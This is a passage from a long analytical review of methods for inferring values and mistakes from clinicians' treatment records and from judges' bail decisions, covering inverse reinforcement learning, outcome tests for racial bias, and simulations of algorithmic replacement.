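An unusual treatment may also suit the patient for reasons missing from the record. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If doctors correctly give a different treatment to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, but the database omits blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might count a quarter of their decisions as mistakes.

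A team including Benac and Doshi-Velez, who had also worked on the pruning study, assumed that doctors act almost optimally and asked how much information would have to be missing for that to be true. They fitted one reward to everyone, then held it fixed and added adjustments for each patient until the doctors' choices looked close to optimal, using a penalty to keep the adjustments as small as possible. In simulations where they knew what was missing, the adjustments were more than twice as large when two hidden facts mattered as when one did.

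They then applied the method to hourly decisions about hypotension in the Boston records, giving the model different amounts of information:

| Information given to the model | Decisions matched by one shared reward | Decisions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
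| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

Doctors' choices look much less erratic once the model adjusts for missing context, and the adjustments shrink when the model has more of the relevant facts. This makes it risky to treat every unexplained decision as a mistake. But the result does not show that the decisions were right, because the researchers fitted the adjustments to the same decisions they were trying to explain. If a doctor made a consistent mistake, the adjustment for that patient would make the mistake look sensible too.

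Doctors may also differ in their goals, or change them during a patient's stay. A doctor might concentrate on raising blood pressure at first and on withdrawing drugs later. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) developed methods that group treatment courses by their apparent reward and methods that let the reward change within a course. Those that let it change outperformed fixed-reward methods on three clinical datasets. However, an unrecorded change in the patient's condition could produce the same shift in treatment as a change in goals. Islam also found that lower-quality courses worsened the results when added without ranking but were useful when ranked. This supports the worry behind pruning such courses, but suggests that discarding them wastes information.

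In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified errors without using consensus. They labelled an action as poor if immediate harm followed and a better option was evident, then fitted a reward to good, mixed and poor versions of the doctors' behaviour. In records of 19,711 courses of sepsis treatment, they estimated that the resulting policy would reduce mortality by 19.6% compared with the best rival method. They acknowledge that several rewards could explain the doctors' decisions. Their reward also depends on their own definition of harm, so it is not purely an estimate of the doctors' values.

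*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues against treating a doctor's departure from a learned policy as evidence of error, and proposes learning from cases in which doctors override an AI system's recommendation. An override shows which alternative the doctor rejected, which an ordinary treatment record does not.

### Estimating bias by fixing the values

Another approach is to state the values in advance and infer how the doctor falls short of them. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, developed a general framework for this. Researchers divide everything that could affect a decision into parts they fix and parts they estimate. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fixes the doctor's rationality and estimates the reward. In their main example, Jarrett and colleagues fixed the reward and estimated three limits on rationality:

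- Flexibility is how readily the decision maker departs from a default pattern of action to pursue the reward.
- Optimism, in their diagnostic example, is how far the decision maker overrates the information in a test.
- Adaptivity concerns how the decision maker copes with surprising changes in belief, and affects how much evidence they require before a diagnosis.

In a simulation used to test the idea, doctors could keep testing a patient or make a diagnosis. They lost 1 point for each test, earned 10 for a correct diagnosis and lost 36 for a wrong one. Each test was right 70% of the time, and half the patients were sick. An unbiased doctor waited for three positive tests in a row before diagnosing disease, which put its probability at 93%. Two biased doctors tended to stop after two, when the true probability was only 84%. One overrated the tests, and the other read them correctly but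 accepted less evidence.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning attributed both doctors' haste to their values. It estimated that the first doctor considered a wrong diagnosis 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good, and the second 2.6 times, a difference well within the margin of error. The true figure was 3.6 for both. With the correct values fixed in advance, the new method could distinguish the two biases.

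In this example, the researchers fixed the reward and also specified how much future rewards count, what an unbiased doctor would believe about the disease and the tests, and which actions a doctor would take by default. They had to fix some of these because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's goals and how well they pursue them.

With real doctors, nobody knows whether the fixed values are right. Jarrett and colleagues applied the method to decisions about brain scans for 1,737 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They assumed that a scan cost 1 unit and that reaching 90% certainty about the patient's condition was worth 2.5. On a scale where zero is neutral, the doctors' optimism was 0.26 across all patients, but below 0.002 for women, for people over 75 and for carriers of a gene that raises the risk. The researchers note that this greater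 caution fits known risk factors. But a doctor who stops ordering scans early might give their cost more weight than the researchers assumed, in which case a difference in values would appear in the results as optimism.

### Rewards from doctors' notes

Doctors' written accounts offer evidence about values that does not depend on assuming their treatments were right. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score each patient's course from 1 to 5, based on the summary that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. They then used records of 25,370 intensive care stays to fit a reward function that gave higher totals to courses with higher scores.

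In tests on existing records, the treatment policy derived from this reward was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than policies based on standard rewards. Mortality was similar to that under policies based on outcome rewards. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries to check the language model's scoring. This comparison tests whether the model read the summaries as a clinician would, but not whether the final reward matches what clinicians are trying to achieve when treating patients.

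The researchers' instructions also fixed part of the ranking, regardless of what was in the summaries. They reserved scores of 1 and 2 for patients who died and 3 to 5 for survivors, so a survivor with severe complications who was close to death still ranked above everyone who had died. Some doctors and families would consider certain survivals worse than death, but the instructions did not allow the model to score them that way.

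## Magistrates setting cash bail in Pennsylvania

American courts set cash bail to get defendants to come to court. A defendant pays money to go home before trial and gets it back if they attend every hearing. Those who cannot pay stay in jail, although they have not been convicted, and may lose their jobs or plead guilty to get out sooner.

*A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (Williams and Kolter, 2021) estimates how 50 magistrates in two Pennsylvania counties weighed missed court dates against jailing people who could not pay, and whether they did so differently for Black and White defendants. Acting here means setting cash bail. A false positive is setting bail for someone who would have come to court without it, and a false negative is releasing someone without bail who then misses court.

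The magistrates could also release a defendant on a written promise to appear, on conditions such as a travel restriction, for a nominal sum such as a dollar, or on unsecured bail, which the defendant owes only after missing court. They had little time to choose. In Philadelphia, hearings usually take place by video and last one to three minutes. Magistrates in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, are supposed to look into a defendant's finances before setting cash bail.

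### Infra-marginality

Researchers often look for bias by comparing averages across groups. A benchmark test compares how often each group gets the harsher decision. An outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed, compares what happens after those decisions. For example, if police searches of minority drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of White drivers, the police may be searching minority drivers on weaker evidence.

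Both tests can mislead, because bias concerns the threshold, while the averages cover everyone on one side of it, including people far from the borderline. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Williams and Kolter illustrate it with two invented groups of defendants, red and blue, and two magistrates. Each magistrate sets cash bail for everyone whose risk of missing court exceeds a threshold:

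| | Even-handed magistrate | Biased magistrate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share given cash bail | Red 55%, blue 35% | Red 55%, blue 35% |
| Average risk among those given it | Red 31.1%, blue 33.5% | Red 31.1%, blue 33.5% |
| Average risk in the whole group | Red 25%, blue 20% | Red 20%, blue 20% |
| Threshold | Red 23%, blue 23% | Red 14%, blue 23% |

A benchmark test and an outcome test would use only the first two rows, which are the same for both magistrates. The even-handed magistrate sees many red defendants with risks slightly above 23%. The biased one sees red defendants whose risks are more spread out, and has to lower the threshold to 14% to reach the same share. The simple threshold formula gives the even-handed magistrate an error-cost ratio of about 3.3 for everyone, and the biased one a ratio of about 6 for red defendants.

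*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) responded with the threshold test, which uses both decisions and outcomes to estimate the distribution of risk in each group and the threshold applied to that group. With only the averages in the table, the estimates would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the distributions. Williams and Kolter adapted the test to bail and added details of each case to estimate risks for individuals.

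*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) proposes trusting the two older tests when they agree. Its proof requires that one group's share of the people at each level of risk steadily rises or falls as risk increases. In the table, both tests point to bias against red defendants, which is wrong for the even-handed magistrate. The proof does not cover that case, because the red share of defendants peaks at a risk of about 29% and is smaller at lower and higher risks.

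### The magistrate's trade-off

Williams and Kolter assign one cost to a missed court date and another to jailing a defendant who can't pay bail. They estimate the ratio of the first cost to the second, which they call τ. This is close to the error-cost ratio, but differs because the model assigns no cost to setting cash bail unnecessarily if the defendant can pay.

Let p₀ be the chance that a defendant misses court without cash bail, p₁ the chance with it, and u the chance that the defendant cannot pay. Setting cash bail is worthwhile when

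τ(p₀ − p₁) ≥ u.

Suppose cash bail would cut a defendant's chance of missing court from 15% to 5%, and there is a 50% chance that the defendant cannot pay. The magistrate should set bail only if τ is at least 0.5/0.1 = 5. If bail would instead cut the chance of missing court from 6% to 3%, τ must be at least 0.5/0.03, or about 17.

The researchers estimated the risks and the costs at the same time. One formula predicts whether a defendant will miss court and another whether the defendant will get out of jail, using age, sex, race, charges, past convictions, type of lawyer and statistics on the defendant's neighbourhood. Because race is a predictor, the estimated risks can differ between Black and White defendants. Each magistrate also has a separate τ for each race. The model is Bayesian, like the 2006 analysis of cervical screening, and starts from the assumption that τ is equally likely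 to be above or below 1. It is also hierarchical, with defendants nested within racial groups and racial groups within magistrates.

The model also assumes that cash bail never makes anyone more likely to miss court and that magistrates never use it to punish defendants or deliberately detain them. The last assumption is doubtful in some places. Williams and Kolter cite a federal court's conclusion that hearing officers in Harris County, Texas, knew the bail they set for poor defendants would keep them in jail.

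### Estimates for 50 magistrates

Williams and Kolter collected 89,751 cases from 2016 to 2019, then dropped those with missing or unusable information. That left 55,417 cases (the "over 50,000" in their abstract), with 35,345 from Allegheny County and 20,072 from Philadelphia. They fitted the model to the 50 most active magistrates. Philadelphia has six arraignment magistrates and Allegheny has 46 district judges, so if those numbers held throughout the study period, at least 44 of the 50 worked in Allegheny.

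The median τ was 19.51 for Black defendants and 8.82 for White defendants. A typical magistrate acted as if one missed court date were about 20 times as bad as jailing a Black defendant who could not pay, but about 9 times as bad as jailing a White one. A few magistrates had values below 1 for White defendants, meaning that they treated jailing a White defendant as worse than a missed court date, but none had values below 1 for Black defendants. The abstract describes the racial difference as uniform, but according to the results section it held for nearly every magistrate.

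Williams and Kolter also compared groups for which they had firm expectations. Magistrates had higher values of τ for felonies than for misdemeanours, as expected, and the season made little difference. The model reproduced the magistrates' rates of setting cash bail, except for magistrates who set it in fewer than 20% of cases. These checks support the model's fit, but they cannot separate the costs of errors from the risk that magistrates perceived.

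The size of τ is much less certain than the finding that it differs by race. Only about 5% of released defendants in Allegheny and 6% in Philadelphia had a recorded missed court date, while other studies of Philadelphia found rates as high as 26%. If cash bail halves the odds of missing court, it lowers a 6% risk by about 3 percentage points and a 26% risk by about 11. With a 50% chance that the defendant cannot pay, the break-even τ is 17 at the 6% risk and 4.5 at the 26% risk. The low rates may be right for these courts, which handle more serious cases, as another source put the average for those in Philadelphia at 4.3%. But the dockets do not record missed appearances consistently.

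The level of τ also depends on how the model handles noise. Suppose cash bail always lowers the risk of missing court by 10 percentage points and half of defendants cannot pay. A magistrate who followed the rule exactly would always set cash bail if τ were above 5. The model instead treats each decision as partly random, and it gives a τ of 21 for a magistrate who set cash bail in 77% of such cases, the average rate in Philadelphia.

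### The price of 82 days of freedom

A decade earlier, Bushway and Gelbach (2010), in *Testing for Racial Discrimination in Bail Setting*, studied how much bail judges set, rather than whether they set it. Their data covered 2,469 felony defendants in five large counties outside Pennsylvania in 2000 and 2002. In their model, a judge weighs the cost of jailing a defendant against the harm the defendant might do if released. Higher bail makes defendants less likely to be released, and makes those who are released less likely to miss court.

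The bail amount helps account for private information, which the judge has but the data lack. If two defendants have the same record and the judge sets higher bail for one of them, the judge must have noticed something that suggested a higher risk of absconding. The amount therefore stands in for what the judge saw. This works only if the judge knows the true risks and sets the best possible bail, and if defendants' choices follow a standard statistical formula.

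Bushway and Gelbach estimated R, the net cost of jailing a defendant divided by the extra cost of a missed court date. To convert R to dollars, they put the cost of 82 days in jail at $8,692 and estimated the cost of crimes by a released defendant at $2,700 if the defendant comes to court and $9,000 if not. The value the judge places on 82 days of the defendant's freedom is then $6,300 × R − $5,992. They did this calculation for Broward County, and the same formula gives the other dollar figures below.

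| County | R, Black defendants | R, White defendants | Value of freedom, Black | Value of freedom, White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broward (Florida) | 1.27 | 2.30 | $2,009 | $8,498 |
| Cook (Chicago) | 1.63 | 1.87 | $4,277 | $5,789 |
| Dallas | 1.61 | 2.36 | $4,151 | $8,876 |
| Harris (Houston) | 1.38 | 1.79 | $2,702 | $5,285 |
| Los Angeles | 1.26 | 1.20 | $1,946 | $1,568 |

In Broward, judges set bail as if a White defendant's freedom were worth about $80 a day more than a Black defendant's. Bushway and Gelbach thought even a gap of $62 a day was too large for differences in lost wages to explain. The gaps don't depend on the exact dollar figures, only on the assumption that jail and missed court dates cost society the same for both races. Rearrest rates give that assumption some support, since police rearrested 22% of the Black defendants who missed court and 20% of the White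 defendants who did.

The estimates are imprecise. After correcting for testing five counties, Bushway and Gelbach found only marginal evidence of a gap in Broward and Dallas and none in the other three. When they split the cases by type of offence, 18 of the 20 gaps disadvantaged Black defendants. Even-handed judges would produce that many only about 1% of the time.

The two studies' estimates differ greatly in level. R has the cost of jail in the numerator, so its inverse is roughly comparable to τ. That inverse is between 0.4 and 0.8 in every county, against τ values of 9 and 20 in Pennsylvania. R is therefore above 1 in every county, which means that jailing someone costs more than releasing a person who is certain to miss court. A judge with those values would never want to detain anyone, and would set bail only because the prospect of losing the money brings people to court. Different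 places and periods might explain part of the difference, but the models probably explain more. The racial gaps are more similar. In Pennsylvania, τ is 2.2 times as high for Black defendants, and the inverse of R is 1.8 times as high in Broward and 1.5 times as high in Dallas.

### Unequal costs and unequal regard

Williams and Kolter conclude that magistrates consider it less harmful for Black defendants to be unable to get out of jail. But they estimated only a ratio, so a magistrate who cared equally about everyone's freedom but considered a missed court date by a Black defendant more harmful would have the same τ.

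Mistaken beliefs could also produce the gap. Suppose a magistrate has a τ of 8.82 for everyone, and cash bail actually lowers the chance of missing court by 3 percentage points for both races. If she believes it lowers the chance by 6.6 points for Black defendants, she will set it for them as readily as someone with accurate beliefs and a τ of about 19.5. That 3.6-point error would account for the whole difference between the medians. Bushway and Gelbach's method has the same weakness, because a judge who overestimates Black defendants' risk will set their bail too high and appear to value their freedom less.

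The magistrates may also have known things that the researchers did not. Williams and Kolter consider whether a defendant had violated probation and how recently the defendant was last arrested highly consequential for bail, but they left both out because the dockets were unclear. They also left out the risk of new crimes. If these factors differ by race among otherwise similar defendants, they could widen or narrow the gap in τ.

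*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that unrecorded facts can undermine a test for racial bias even when they are unrelated to race. It examines *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018), which used quasi-random assignment to find the defendants whom judges were only just willing to release. Comparing these marginal defendants avoids infra-marginality. The test indicates bias against Black defendants if marginal White defendants commit more misconduct before trial than marginal Black defendants do.

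Suppose a judge releases defendants with jobs if their risk of misconduct is at most 30%, because they would lose their jobs in jail, and defendants without jobs if it is at most 10%. She applies this rule to both races. Half the defendants of each race have jobs, but the researcher does not know which ones. The Black defendants with jobs all have risks far below 30%, and those without jobs have risks around 10%. The White defendants with jobs have risks around 30%, and those without jobs all have risks far above 10%. Her marginal Black defendants therefore have a risk of 10%, and her marginal White defendants have a risk of 30%. The researcher would conclude that she is biased against Black defendants, although she treats both races alike. Canay and colleagues prove that the test can also miss real bias or get its direction wrong.

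The test works if each judge has one fixed risk threshold for each race. This assumption rules out other prejudices, other aims, and prediction errors that vary with unrecorded facts. It also implies that the marginal defendants of more lenient judges should be riskier. Canay and colleagues point out that in Arnold's estimates, misconduct among marginal Black defendants stayed roughly flat as leniency rose, and misconduct among marginal White defendants perhaps fell.

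Williams and Kolter's model depends on a similar restriction, since it gives each magistrate a single τ per race. Their own results cast doubt on this restriction, because magistrates had a higher τ for felonies. If a magistrate's Black defendants faced felony charges more often than her White defendants, her higher τ for felonies would raise the τ estimated for Black defendants, even if she treated people on the same charge identically. Estimating τ separately for each combination of race and offence would show how much of the gap remains.

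Whether a mistaken belief counts as bias depends partly on the definition. Arnold and colleagues include inaccurate stereotypes as well as racial animus. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defines bias as a departure from accurate prediction, which the test can detect under weaker assumptions. But according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, a judge who fails the test may simply be making systematic mistakes. Anyone trying to recover values has to distinguish such mistakes from racial animus, because accurate information about risk would change the decisions of a mistaken magistrate but not those of one who is less troubled by jailing Black defendants.

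The two explanations are hardest to separate when a magistrate misjudges what defendants can pay. If 60% of her Black defendants cannot pay and she believes that only 30% cannot, she will set cash bail at half the τ that the decision seems to require. A few questions at the hearing might correct this factual error. But if she routinely asks White defendants what they can afford but not Black defendants, her ignorance may result from caring less about whether Black defendants go to jail.

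## New York City judges deciding on pretrial release

New York City is a better place than Pennsylvania to look for prediction mistakes because New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. This leaves fewer legitimate goals that could explain a surprising decision. Acting here means detaining a defendant, either by refusing bail or by setting an amount the defendant does not pay. A false positive is detaining someone who would have come to court, and a false negative is releasing someone who then misses it.

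In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) collected 758,027 cases from November 2008 to November 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release the defendant. They set some aside for a final check and worked with the remaining 554,689. Judges released 73.6% of these defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on four fifths of these cases and tested it on the rest. The model could learn only from released defendants, because those in jail had no chance to miss court. It used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether they would miss court.

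The model predicted a 62.6% risk of missing court for the riskiest 1% of defendants, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, so the judges had not simply picked out the safe ones. A judge who knowingly released people at that risk would need a detention threshold of at least 56.3%, which implies an error-cost ratio of at most about 0.8. A judge might well consider needless weeks in jail worse than a missed hearing, as this ratio implies, but a judge with such a high threshold should detain hardly anyone at low risk.

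### Whom the stricter judges detain

New York assigns judges to arraignment shifts by rota, so judges working in the same courthouse on the same weekday in the same month see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group's release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower. If both groups judged risk well and differed only in how much risk they would accept, the stricter group would have detained the same kinds of people as the lenient group, plus the riskiest of those the lenient group released.

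This comparison avoids the selective labels problem because the outcome is recorded for everyone the lenient judges released. The researchers could remove the defendants with the highest predicted risk from that group until the release rate matched the stricter judges', then count how many of the rest missed court.

The stricter judges could have drawn all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group, and the rest came from across the risk distribution. These judges detained 6.6 percentage points more defendants and reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. If they had detained defendants in order of predicted risk, the same increase in detentions would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%, and an increase of only 2.8 points would have achieved the 9.9% reduction. The other three groups of judges showed similar patterns.

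Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger in the courtroom, in which case the model would get credit for the judges' skill. If they were, the defendants they released would be safer than defendants with similar files whom other judges released. The researchers trained a model only on the lenient judges' releases and used it to predict outcomes for the other judges' releases. The predictions were about right, so the lenient judges don't seem to have been better at spotting danger.

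The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. It never used data on who missed court, so it could only reproduce the judges' usual response to a given file. The real judges did worse than this model, though they should have done better if their departures from their usual response reflected useful private information. Raising the share of defendants detained by 6.6 percentage points, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to detain, would have reduced missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with the judges' 9.9%.

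Averaging many judges' opinions might explain part of that gain, but the researchers also built separate models to imitate individual judges with at least 5,000 cases each, and these outperformed the real decisions too. Much of the inconsistency in how judges treated similar files therefore seems to have been noise, such as a reaction to a defendant's appearance. The judges were least consistent with high-risk defendants, some of whom they treated as low-risk.

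### Less crime or less jail

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a rule that released defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest. For people the judges had detained, the researchers estimated outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files. In the published version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) report that the rule could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court, because that was the outcome the New York model predicted.

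If judges saw warning signs that the files lacked, the filled-in outcomes are too optimistic. As a worst case, the researchers assumed that everyone the most lenient judges would have detained was certain to miss court. The simulated gains shrank to about 14% less crime or 19% less jailing. They remained substantial because most of the reduction in crime came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose behavior was therefore on record. The researchers also assumed that judges would always follow the rule. In national data on 151,461 felony defendants, a similar simulation reduced crime by 18.8% or jailing by 24.5%.

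A larger worry is that the judges were pursuing goals that were not in the model. A judge might release a defendant because he has a job and three children, even though he is likely to miss court. An analysis based only on missed court dates would count this release as an error, although the judge may have predicted the defendant's behaviour correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias. They chose to study bail partly because the law gives judges such a narrow task. At sentencing, a judge also weighs retribution, deterrence and remorse, so better predictions of reoffending would not show that the sentences were wrong.

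The researchers also checked the other goals they could measure. With the number of people in jail unchanged, releasing defendants by their predicted risk of missing court would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. Minority defendants made up 90.1% of the simulated jail population, compared with 88.9% under the judges, and requiring the rule to match the judges' racial shares preserved almost all of the gain. So if a judge was accepting more missed court dates in order to reduce violence or jail fewer minority defendants, the judge was doing so inefficiently.

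The data did not include defendants' jobs or families, so the researchers relied on indirect evidence from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which judges changed their decisions after receiving risk-based guidelines. They argue that judges who were already serving their own goals well would have ignored the guidelines. But a judge might also follow a guideline to avoid blame.

### A test that allows costs to vary

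Rambachan argues that comparing the pooled decisions of many judges with a model can reveal mistakes only under strong assumptions. The judges must all give the two errors the same relative weights, apply those weights to every defendant and have equally good private information. Otherwise a judge who is simply more reluctant to jail the young might appear mistaken. Rambachan instead tests each judge separately, checking whether any error costs could explain that judge's decisions.

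The researcher chooses which recorded features may affect the costs of errors and assumes that the rest affect only the risk. If race and age may affect the costs, the judge may weigh errors in any way that depends only on those two, and may have any private information. Her beliefs must be accurate, meaning that, averaged over her private information, they match the true rate at which defendants with the same recorded features miss court.

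Such a judge applies the same risk threshold to all defendants of the same race and age. She releases people only when she puts their risk at or below the threshold, so in any category of criminal record, the share of released defendants who miss court cannot be above it. She detains people only when she puts their risk at or above the threshold, so the share of detained defendants who would have missed court cannot be below it in any category.

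Let R(k) be the rate of missed court among the defendants she released in category k, and let D(k) be the highest rate that could be true of those she detained in that category. Then, within each race and age group,

highest R(k) ≤ lowest D(k).

The two sides of the inequality may come from different categories, which makes the test harder to pass. Rambachan also proves the converse, that if the inequality holds in every group, some combination of costs, private information and accurate beliefs would produce exactly the recorded decisions.

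The limit D(k) comes from comparing judges with similar caseloads, as in the first section's example of a strict and a lenient judge. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 low-risk and 500 high-risk defendants of the same race and age, and that more lenient judges hear the same mix. In the low-risk category, she releases 900 people, of whom 81 miss court, and detains 100. The lenient judges release 980 of their 1,000, and 100 miss court. Even if all 20 people they detain would also have missed court, the low-risk group contains at most 120 people who would do so. Since 81 of these are among the people the first judge released, at most 39 are among her 100 detainees.

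| Category | Released | Missed court, among released | Would have missed court, among detained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk | 900 of 1,000 | 9% | At most 39% |
| High-risk | 200 of 500 | 45% | At most 80% |

The judge's releases imply a threshold of at least 45%, the highest rate among the released, and so an error-cost ratio of at most 1.2. Her detentions imply a threshold of at most 39%, the lowest limit among the detained, and so a ratio of at least 1.6. No ratio satisfies both conditions, so the judge fails the test.

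She could also have done better however she weighed the two kinds of error. If she had released the 100 low-risk detainees and instead detained 100 of the released high-risk defendants, chosen at random, she would have jailed the same number of people. This would have prevented about 45 missed court dates and added at most 39, so she would also have jailed fewer people who would have appeared in court.

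If only 30% of the released high-risk defendants had missed court, she would have passed the test. Her threshold could then be anywhere from 30% to 39%, and her ratio anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3. The test gives a range of implied weights only for judges who pass.

Without the lenient judges, the limit would be 100% and nobody could fail. But the limit does not require them to rank defendants as our judge does, unlike the bounds on thresholds in the first section.

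### Who fails, and on which defendants

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who heard at least 5,000 each. Grouping defendants by every recorded feature would have left about four cases per group, so he divided them into ten bands of risk, as predicted by a model trained on defendants whom other judges had released. He then compared released defendants in the five riskiest bands with detained defendants in the five safest.

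When one runs the same test on 25 judges, a few may fail by chance, so the last column below corrects for this:

| Features that may affect the costs | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and felony charge | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

Rambachan's conclusion that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from the lowest corrected figure, five judges out of 25. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* applies the figure to judges in general, but the other 240 judges in the data had too few cases to be tested. The judges who passed the test may also make systematic mistakes, since the doctor who doubled every risk would pass too.

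Allowing race or age to affect the costs makes little difference, so discrimination or leniency towards the young does not explain most of the failures. The rise to eight judges in the last row is odd, because letting another feature affect the costs allows more ways to justify a judge's decisions and should never turn a pass into a fail. Rambachan estimated the risk bands separately for each version, and the rise probably comes from the changes in the bands and sampling error.

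A bigger concern is that the analysis may leave out a feature that matters. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes how family circumstances could undermine the result. The records don't show whether a defendant is married. If some family circumstance made defendants more likely to miss court and also made judges more reluctant to jail them, judges would release risky people on purpose and could fail the test. So a failure shows that either the judge's predictions or the researcher's assumption about the costs of errors is wrong.

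Rambachan and Ludwig also tested other outcomes. When they counted either a missed court date or a re-arrest, at least 64% of the judges failed. This is weaker evidence of bad predictions than it seems, because a judge could also fail by obeying New York law, which did not allow detention based on the risk of re-arrest. When they treated missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime as separate outcomes, at least 20% still failed. This partly addresses omitted payoff bias, but it covers only goals that concern the defendant's behaviour.

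For every judge who failed before the correction, the largest violation of the inequality involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk bands. Nine of the 12 largest violations concerned Black defendants when the costs could depend on race and age, and 13 of 14 did when the costs could depend on race and felony charge. Every judge's decisions satisfied the inequality in the six middle bands, but the differences in risk are smallest there, so misrankings would also be hardest to detect.

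Rambachan calls the underlying error underreaction, meaning that a judge's beliefs about risk vary too little between low-risk and high-risk defendants. Suppose the true risk of missing court is 10% in the lowest band and 50% in the highest. The odds are then 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, a ninefold difference. A judge who believes the risks are 20% and 40% sees odds of 1 to 4 and 2 to 3, which differ by a factor of less than three. The failing judges underreacted wherever the estimates were precise enough to tell. The method measures only the difference between bands, so it cannot show whether a judge underestimates the risk of high-risk defendants or overestimates that of low-risk ones.

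For the median failing judge, at least 31% of decisions are inconsistent with any values or private information, when race and age are allowed to affect the costs of errors. Rambachan and Ludwig also estimate that avoiding that judge's mistakes would be worth as much as cutting the share of released defendants who miss court by 9.9 percentage points. This is hard to take literally, because only 14.6% of the defendants these judges released missed court. Rambachan explains that the calculation applies to a worst case after defendants are grouped into bands, so neither the 31% nor the 9.9 points is an average.

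### Replacing some of the decisions

Rambachan next simulated handing the decisions to an algorithm that detains every defendant whose predicted risk is above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how society weighs the two errors, so he tried many relative weights. Since nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, he compared the worst plausible result for the judges with the worst plausible result for the algorithm.

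For the judges who failed the test, replacing all their decisions with the algorithm's improved the worst case at most error-cost ratios. But when an unnecessary detention was between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date (error-cost ratios of about 1.3 to 3.3), the algorithm did no better than the judges or did worse, and for some ratios the loss was as large as 25%.

Rambachan suggests that if society's ratio lies between 1.3 and 3.3, these judges' values may be close to society's, and that their private information about most defendants then outweighs the benefit of the algorithm's consistency. If so, this range roughly indicates how the judges themselves weigh the errors. It is far below the typical ratios of about 9 and 20 for Pennsylvania's magistrates, although the Pennsylvania study modelled cash bail rather than detention.

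Letting the algorithm decide only the cases in the two lowest and two highest risk bands worked better than replacing the judge entirely. The worst case was at least as good as under the judge alone at every ratio, and up to 20% better. This partial replacement corrected the decisions in which judges ignored large differences in risk, and let judges use their private information in the other cases. For judges who passed the test, full replacement made the worst case worse at some ratios.

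These comparisons are between the algorithm's worst case and the judge's worst case. The two may rest on different assumptions about detained defendants, so a better worst case does not guarantee a better outcome. The data also predate New York's 2019 reform, which greatly changed when judges can set bail.

### Release rates for equally risky defendants

Because Rambachan's test allows race to affect the costs, a judge who holds Black defendants to a harsher threshold can pass it. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) measured racial disparities directly, using data from the same city and years. Judges released 76.7% of White defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. The researchers asked how much of this gap would remain between White and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

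This is their measure of disparate impact, a concept in American law that covers unjustified effects on a racial group, whether or not anyone intended them. It includes indirect effects, such as the gap that results when judges give too much weight to a type of charge that is more common among Black defendants, even if they never consider race. Many studies adjust for charges and criminal records, but Arnold and colleagues chose not to because this would hide part of the effect. When they did adjust, their estimate fell by 17%.

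The researchers needed to know what share of all defendants of each race, including those detained, would miss court or be re-arrested if released. No judge released everyone, so they could not observe this share directly. Instead, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of such misconduct among the people that judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. Their main estimates were 34.6% for White defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

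The rest is arithmetic. These are the citywide figures per 1,000 defendants of each race:

| | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released | 767 | 695 |
| Released and then misbehaved | 204 | 231 |
| Would misbehave if everyone were released | 346 | 436 |
| Release rate among those who would behave | 563 of 654 (86%) | 464 of 564 (82%) |
| Release rate among those who would misbehave | 204 of 346 (59%) | 231 of 436 (53%) |

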